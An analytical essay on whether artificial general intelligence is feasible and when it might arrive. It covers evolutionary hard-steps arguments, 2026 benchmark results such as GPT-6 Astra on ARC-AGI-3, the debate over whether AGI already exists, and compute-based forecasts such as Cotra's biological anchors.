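Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly complex brains was probably not extremely hard. Their conclusion depends on two conditions. One is that these brains work in a way that evolution could have extended to human level. A chess program plays better than any person, but nobody can turn its method into general intelligence by enlarging it, and a crow's brain might be limited in the same way.

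The other condition is that the shared ancestor wasn't extraordinarily lucky. Eyes with very different anatomy evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the earliest neurons might likewise have made intelligence possible in octopuses, crows and people. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would weaken this worry, but others disagree.

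No other living species has human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show that the last stage in reaching it was easy. The lack of other such species doesn't show that this stage was hard either, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans, for example, may have helped to drive the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that tool use, problem-solving and the passing on of learned behaviour all occur in other animals to some degree. That makes a gradual path to human intelligence more plausible, but even a small difference in each ability could have required an unlikely change in the brain.

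### The timing of the steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it usually took much longer, it would evolve on only a few planets, and mostly late, as it did on Earth. Carter thought it would be an odd coincidence for the typical time to match the habitable period, so he concluded that the typical time is probably much longer.

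Later writers have used the same reasoning to limit the number of hard steps. A hard step is one whose expected wait is longer than the whole habitable period, even once everything it depends on is in place. If evolution must complete n such steps in order, the chance of finishing them within time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that finish within a habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is

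(t/T)ⁿ.

The table uses t = 4.5 billion years and T = 5.6 billion.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

We can therefore be fairly sure that our history didn't contain dozens of hard steps. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), gives the average time to finish n hard steps as n/(n + 1) of the period available. For five steps in 5.6 billion years, that is about 4.7 billion years, close to the time it took on Earth.

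But timing is almost no evidence of how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks in a row, and an audience that hears only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that takes 100 hours on average and one that takes a million years will both appear to have taken about a quarter of an hour. Four steps with an expected wait of 450 habitable periods each would lower the chance of success to about 1 in 10¹², the rate in the hard hypothesis, and with so few steps Earth's timing would still be quite ordinary.

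Some obstacles would not show up in the timing. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) describes "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be retried. For instance, the first nervous system to evolve might spread so widely that no other kind could compete. If only one possible design in a trillion could develop into a human brain, nearly every planet would be stuck with one that couldn't, but the few planets that got a workable design would show no unusual delay.

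Timing is more informative about recent history. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence. The other three would fall more or less at random in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is about 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4%. This is why Shulman and Bostrom expect at most one hard step since the split. That step, if it occurred, could be the one that engineers most need to reproduce.

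Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They suggest that intelligence came late because complex animals needed conditions that the early Earth lacked, such as an atmosphere rich in oxygen. They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once really did. Amoebas called *Paulinella* acquired their own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did, and biologists know of only three species that have them. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

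They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, Carter's argument that intelligence is rare is much weaker, and the long delay has little bearing on AI, since engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up. But the calculation that limits the number of hard steps since the chimpanzee split would also be unsupported, because it assumes that steps happen at random, with a constant chance per unit of time.

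Taken together, the evidence supports different conclusions about different stretches of the history of life.

| Stretch of history | Evidence | Can it be shown to be easy? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life to the first nervous systems | Surviving lineages share much of this history, and the timing allows several hard steps | No, but engineers can skip most of it |
| First nervous systems to crows, elephants and octopuses | Complex brains evolved several times | Probably, unless the shared ancestor was unusually lucky |
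| Clever animals to humans | One known case, with time for at most one hard step since the chimpanzee split | No |

A weaker form of the evolutionary argument still holds. Several ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve now look unlikely, which should make us somewhat more confident that engineers can produce it. The evidence is weakest for the last row, which matters most for AGI.

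### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Engineers who couldn't design an intelligent system might try to evolve one. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate, within a year, every nervous system of the last billion years.

They start with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, and generously give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raise to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The cost of simulating a neuron in real time ranges from about one operation a second, for models that lump many neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ for very detailed ones. The computer would therefore need between

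10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ and 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴

operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom give the lower figure as 10³¹, but their own inputs multiply to 10³⁴.

The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10¹⁶ operations a second. They assumed that computing power would grow tenfold every 6.7 years, at which rate reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ about 190. They concluded that even a century of such progress would not be enough. Hardware for AI work, which can use less precise arithmetic, has since improved faster than that. But a data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach only 10²¹, 13 orders of magnitude short of the lower figure.

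Engineers simulating evolution could save a great deal of computation by selecting only for intelligence. Natural selection also works on resistance to parasites, keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and often selects against large brains because they use so much energy. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to tell which. More computation may also be needed, because their figures leave out the bodies and surroundings of the simulated animals. A simple artificial environment might be enough, or even better than a realistic one, but nobody has shown this for general intelligence.

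The selection effect could make the computation required much larger. One run of Earth's history sets an upper limit on the computation that AGI requires only if a similar run would probably succeed, though some forecasters use estimates of this kind as an upper limit. Engineers should expect to need about ten runs if intelligence evolves in 1 run in 10, and a trillion if it evolves in 1 in 10¹², which would raise the range to between 10⁴⁶ and 10⁵⁶ operations a second.

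That increase applies only to luck after the first nervous systems, where the simulation begins. If the origin of life was the trillion-to-one event, engineers can ignore it. The octopuses and crows are therefore relevant even if life itself is extremely rare, because they make it less likely that most of the luck came during the evolution of brains.

### The genetic difference from chimpanzees

In his essay published by the Oxford Martin School, David Deutsch makes a different argument from evolution. Humans can create explanations and, in his view, apes can't. He concludes that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so the answer "cannot be all that difficult".

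Geneticists count about 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, a little over 1% of the total, along with several million places where one species has gained or lost a stretch of DNA. A compact list of the single-letter differences would fill about 40 megabytes. Roughly half of them arose in the chimpanzee lineage, and most of the rest probably have no effect on the brain, so the important changes may take up very little space. Deutsch is right that this limits how much new inherited information the human ability required.

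However, the limit applies only to the changes needed to turn an ape into a human. A software update of a few kilobytes can add an impressive feature to a large program, but only because the feature uses code that is already there. The changes that turned apes into humans may similarly depend on an ape's vision, memory and social learning. Deutsch could reply that creating explanations is a different kind of ability from anything apes do. But a new kind of ability can still depend on older ones, and an engineer who started without those would have to build them too.

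A small change can also be very hard to find. Suppose the crucial change was 20 particular letters of DNA, useless unless all were right. They would take up only five bytes, but there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², ways to fill 20 positions, so a random attempt would succeed about once in a trillion tries. Evolution may instead have had a gradual path, with each letter bringing some benefit, but the size of the difference doesn't show whether it did.

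Another complication is that DNA has an effect only through the cells that read it. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If the cells that give rise to neurons divided once or twice more before stopping, that alone could account for roughly this difference. Changing a few letters of DNA might be enough to cause the extra divisions, because the cells already contain everything needed to build and connect neurons. Such a change would be useful only if the brain's existing design was already worth enlarging.

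The genome also leaves a great deal to upbringing and culture, but a human upbringing evidently doesn't make up for the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and continued for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak. Chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech, so this wasn't a fair test of language, but later chimpanzees who learned hand signs acquired little that resembled grammar.

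The genetic difference isn't enough without culture, either. People who lived 50,000 years ago had nearly the same DNA as people today, but no writing, algebra or physics. An educated adult, the standard in some definitions of AGI, relies on knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations and that isn't in the genome. Deutsch's argument can at most limit how complex the ability to acquire and extend that knowledge is. Engineers are better placed to supply the knowledge itself, because people have already written much of it down.

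## What existing AI systems add to the case

If engineers had already built an AGI, that would show AGI is possible under known science, without any argument from the brain. It would also remove a doubt that the brain leaves open, since Penrose can hold that brains exploit an undiscovered law of physics. Chip designers rely only on known physics, so a program on ordinary chips that matched human abilities would show that known physics is enough.

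A system with only some human abilities is evidence only that machines can have those abilities. Even if a different program matched people on each of a thousand tasks, that wouldn't show that a single program could do everything people can. Engineers could combine the programs and add a switch that picks the right one for each task, but people can also learn tasks outside the thousand, and the combined system would have no program for those.

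Partial systems are useful for refuting arguments that no machine can do something. Such an argument fails as soon as one machine does it, even if that machine can do little else. A machine's failure is much weaker evidence that no machine can succeed, because it shows only what that machine can't do. If there is a barrier to AGI, it must lie among the abilities that no machine has yet. Fewer of those remain as systems improve, but engineers tend to solve the easier problems first, so success with most abilities doesn't guarantee success with the rest.

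### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan their moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

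The scores come from two harnesses, programs that connect a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can continue them. The table gives some of the results, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
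|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With the Standard harness, the model is like a player who forgets everything between turns except what is in a notebook. OpenAI had already seen the effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, where no leading model had got past the first level.

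The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies' models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower figure came from the Standard harness, as TNW admits about its own coverage. The 99.9% still counts as evidence of what a machine can do, because the harness is as artificial as the model. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

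ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from little experience, but they lost it on this test.

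People still use far less energy than machines. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to run a player's brain would cost about 0.07 cents a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817. If only 1% of that went on electricity at the same price, it would have bought about 940 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for more than five years. So a machine can apparently use experience as efficiently as people do while using far more energy.

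ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told the Australian Computer Society that the test covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

### Mathematics and office work

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, can take specialists weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4. The score shows that a machine can solve research-level problems that somebody else has stated precisely, but it doesn't measure whether the machine can choose a problem worth solving. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to many of them, so its score is weaker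 evidence than the same score on problems the company couldn't have seen.

Astra does less well at ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by operating software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

Newer models have the same weakness. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second on a combined index of tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Another Artificial Analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, asks for figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's spending on medical transport under Medicaid. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

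Two different kinds of model could produce that figure. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about 62.5% of them right five times running, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. A model that always answered the same 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failed the rest would get the same score. An employer would have to check all of the first model's work, because its occasional errors could be anywhere, while the second model would lack some of the skills.

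### Contamination, faulty tests and tuning

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests contamination, meaning that those solutions were in their training data.

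These defects can push a score in opposite directions. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers a capable model's score. A model that has memorised the expected solution passes the same test, so contamination can let a weaker model outscore a stronger one.

SWE-bench Pro uses some private code to reduce contamination, and leading models scored only about 23% on it at first. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. But contamination is hard to rule out, and they cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method detects it reliably in all circumstances.

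Developers can also tune their models to a test. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith connect such practices with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

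They don't treat any of this as proof that AGI is impossible, and they write that the audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility". Their claim covers every machine anyone will ever build, while each audit finds fault with one test.

### Unseen tasks and open problems

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that developers can't tune for, which use constantly renewed data that the models have never seen. They say that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes). Taken literally, this is already false, because Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and the model had to learn each one by playing it. Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss these results, although their paper is dated five weeks later.

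A better reply is that the games are new but not new in kind. ARC Prize has published some of the environments, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about surroundings that change unpredictably. Astra's result therefore refutes the claim that machines can handle only what was in their training data, but not the claim that they can't handle an open environment.

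Newly solved open problems are better evidence against contamination, because a system can't memorise a solution that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture, from the 1970s, says that in any network where every line belongs to a loop, one can choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) mentions a claimed proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. A claim that big deserves little weight until mathematicians have confirmed it.

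Experts can check a proof line by line, so a faulty answer key can't spoil this kind of evidence either. But companies announce their successes and rarely say how many problems they tried. A single success still shows that a machine can do such work, though the success rate might be anything from one in two to one in a thousand. Mathematics may also suit machines unusually well, because a program can practise on millions of problems with checkable answers. Nobody can supply that kind of practice for running a school or calming a frightened patient.

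### Whether AGI already exists

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, already are AGI. They are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Johnson's account for the university, they require AGI to have breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each. They don't require perfection or a human-like way of thinking, nor do they require mastery of everything, since no person has that.

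Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second is expert achievement, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this would be enough for us to call a person intelligent.

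Some people who argue that existing language models are generally intelligent answer objections by pointing to humans with the same shortcomings. They compare the facts that models invent to people's false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move and communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Each reply shows that general intelligence can survive one defect, but not that it can survive all of them at once. Henry Molaison was still intelligent after an operation left him unable to form lasting memories, but he had learned to talk and reason before it, and he couldn't have learned a new profession afterwards.

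In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares this claim with the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI has a test of professional work, GDPval, but published no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI therefore left Astra largely untested against its own definition of AGI.

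Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang had made a similar claim months earlier, using a modest definition under which an AI agent would qualify as AGI if it created a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

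Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and his colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on well-known tests is no substitute. Some of their evidence concerns reliability. When models and people rated the trustworthiness of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people held back. This difference in ability counts against AGI on any definition that requires good judgement. Their economic evidence is weaker because it includes 2023 studies and productivity forecasts, which can't show what a model released in late 2026 can do.

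Critics also object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 two psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with new photographs too. This doesn't show that pigeons understand photographs as we do. But the many other things a pigeon can't do show that it isn't generally intelligent. If AGI means matching human abilities, the process inside a system matters only as a clue to how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

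Marcus's first reaction to Astra, quoted by gleem in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that multiple reports suggest the model is "a genuine advance". Forrester complains that Marcus has himself moved the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superhuman intelligence.

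The people who coined or popularised the term disagree as well. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, who helped promote the idea of AGI before companies adopted it, has used Astra and says it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early proponent, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet.

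| Standard for AGI | Do systems in late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, and they have since about 2023 |
| Breadth and depth comparable to one person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, according to its proposers |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | In the ARC-AGI-3 games, counting actions; not shown for skills in general |
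| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown |
| Learning from less reading than a person does (Bach) | No |

The people in this dispute agree about most of the facts in the table, so a new test result would settle little between them, though it could settle whether a system meets one stated standard. That result would depend on the mix of tasks in the test, as Majumdar emphasises. Suppose a system always fails at one kind of task and succeeds at all others. It would score 99% on a test where that kind makes up 1% of the tasks, but succeed only 70% of the time in a job where it makes up 30% of the work. Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. People can still gather good evidence about a particular system, as they do about job applicants.

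We can assess the known-science claim without settling this dispute. Anyone who accepts one of the easier standards for AGI should regard the claim as proved by that standard. Today's systems are partial evidence that a machine could match people across most or all cognitive tasks, including reliable work over long periods. They show that ordinary computers can converse, prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games, and this evidence doesn't depend on Deutsch's principle or any theory of the brain.

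### The present method and other methods

Many critics of language models believe that AGI is possible. Gary Marcus told a conference in December 2025 that these models are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. He thinks they will probably never bring the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Yann LeCun also expects machines to match people one day, but he doesn't expect this of machines trained mainly to predict text, because they learn too little about how the physical world behaves.

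In a survey of researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the 76% may include people who are certain that AGI is possible. Their answers also predate GPT-5 and Astra, and the same people might answer differently today.

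The case for scaling rests on the observation that larger models trained on more data have made fewer errors. Marcus objects that this pattern, like the long run of improvements in computer chips, is not a law of nature. He is right that it could end, but that would only show a limit of one way of building AI. It would not affect the claim that artificial general intelligence is possible under known science.

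The present method is also becoming harder to define. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact algebraic notation for the games and used it to keep track of objects and plan its moves. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict guards' paths. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notation as vindication. If OpenAI reaches AGI with systems like this, supporters of scaling and their critics could both claim they were right.

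## From "possible" to "by when"

Someone who is sure that AGI is possible still has to estimate when it will arrive. The rules of probability split that estimate into two factors:

P(AGI by T) = P(F) × P(AGI by T | F).

T is a year, and F is the claim that AGI is feasible, meaning that people could build it at some time, however far off. The vertical bar means "given that". The equation is exact because AGI can't arrive by any year unless F is true.

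The arguments from the brain and from the universality of computation raise P(F). But even if P(F) is 1, P(AGI by T | F) can be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows three people who all set P(F) to 1 in 2026. Each thinks AGI has a constant chance h of arriving in any year if it hasn't already, so the chance of AGI within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Chance per year (h) | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
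|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 7% |
| 1% | 21% | 52% |
| 5% | 71% | 98% |

All three are certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and no argument about possibility can show which of them is right about 2050.

A proof that AGI is feasible would most change the forecasts of people who doubt that it is. Suppose two people both think that AGI, if feasible, has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. One thinks AGI is 90% likely to be feasible and so forecasts 27%, while the other thinks it is 10% likely and forecasts 3%. The proof would raise both forecasts to 30%, a small change for the first person and a tenfold increase for the second.

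### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives figures that fit this equation fairly well. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

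The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The experts also estimated the chance of this happening by particular dates, assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying each of these estimates by 80% gives the overall chance by that date.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
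| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be misleading, because the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

Even the 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median forecast. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 80% and 20% respectively. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the three forecasters' own overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 64% and 20%, which have a median of 30%.

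The 80% is also not an estimate of P(F). The other 20% includes the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that it arrives after 2100, that people decide not to build it, that it costs too much to meet the definition, and that the panel can't agree that it exists. An expert certain that AGI is feasible could still have answered 80%.

### The brain's computing power

Some forecasters have tried to predict when artificial general intelligence will arrive by estimating how much computation the brain performs and when people will be able to afford that much. They usually count floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

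*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does. Its main method counts the signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

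Another method sets an upper limit on how many operations the brain can do per second. By Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the same limit applies to operations.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough. He saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹, and warned that the science is far from settled.

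In 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about $10,000. Ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵ for $100,000. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, plenty of laboratories could already afford enough computing power to run an AGI, but nobody had the software. He therefore says his estimate doesn't imply that machines will match the brain any time soon.

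In machine learning, training a model takes far more computation than running it once. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

### Biological anchors

In a draft report, also from 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating how much computation it would take to train. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and asked how much computation had gone into training it. The question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted them.

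| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Operations (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
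| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have ever performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A few seconds may be enough for a system that answers simple questions, while one that runs a company might need months. The training cost is roughly

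C = F × H × N,

where F is the number of operations for each second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of examples. With F = 10¹⁶, H = 30 and N = 3 × 10¹⁴, C is about 10³². A horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, using three trends:

1. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years.
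2. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
3. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

Together, these multiply what a developer can afford by about 2.5 each year. For each year, Cotra calculated the chance that a developer could afford the required amount. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

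These dates don't follow from the brain's example alone, because Cotra also had to assume that training a machine takes an amount of computation related to what brains or evolution used. Her lowest and highest anchors for that amount differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the brain's example does little to narrow the estimate.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He accepts that the brain shows AGI to be possible, but argues that the date depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but they have no such graph for the other two.

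He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. The comparison is a fair warning, but computation is surely a better guide than energy, since developers have repeatedly improved their systems by training them with more computation.

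Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier failures. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it by 2002, but no AGI followed.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's figures are best read as a soft upper limit. If a huge training run would work, AGI should arrive by the time someone can afford one, and earlier if someone finds a cheaper method. On his blog, Cold Takes, he called her method the best available for estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

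This reply depends on whether a huge training run would work. Yudkowsky suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, would stop improving not far beyond that level, however large it became. Later models have gone much further, which counts against his guess, but their developers also changed how they train them, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

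Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Each year, the computation used for training grew 3.6-fold, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as useful.

Cotra's largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

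A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. If AGI requires 10³⁴, effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹. This would take about 20 years, until 2040, if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than 11 years, until 2031, if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

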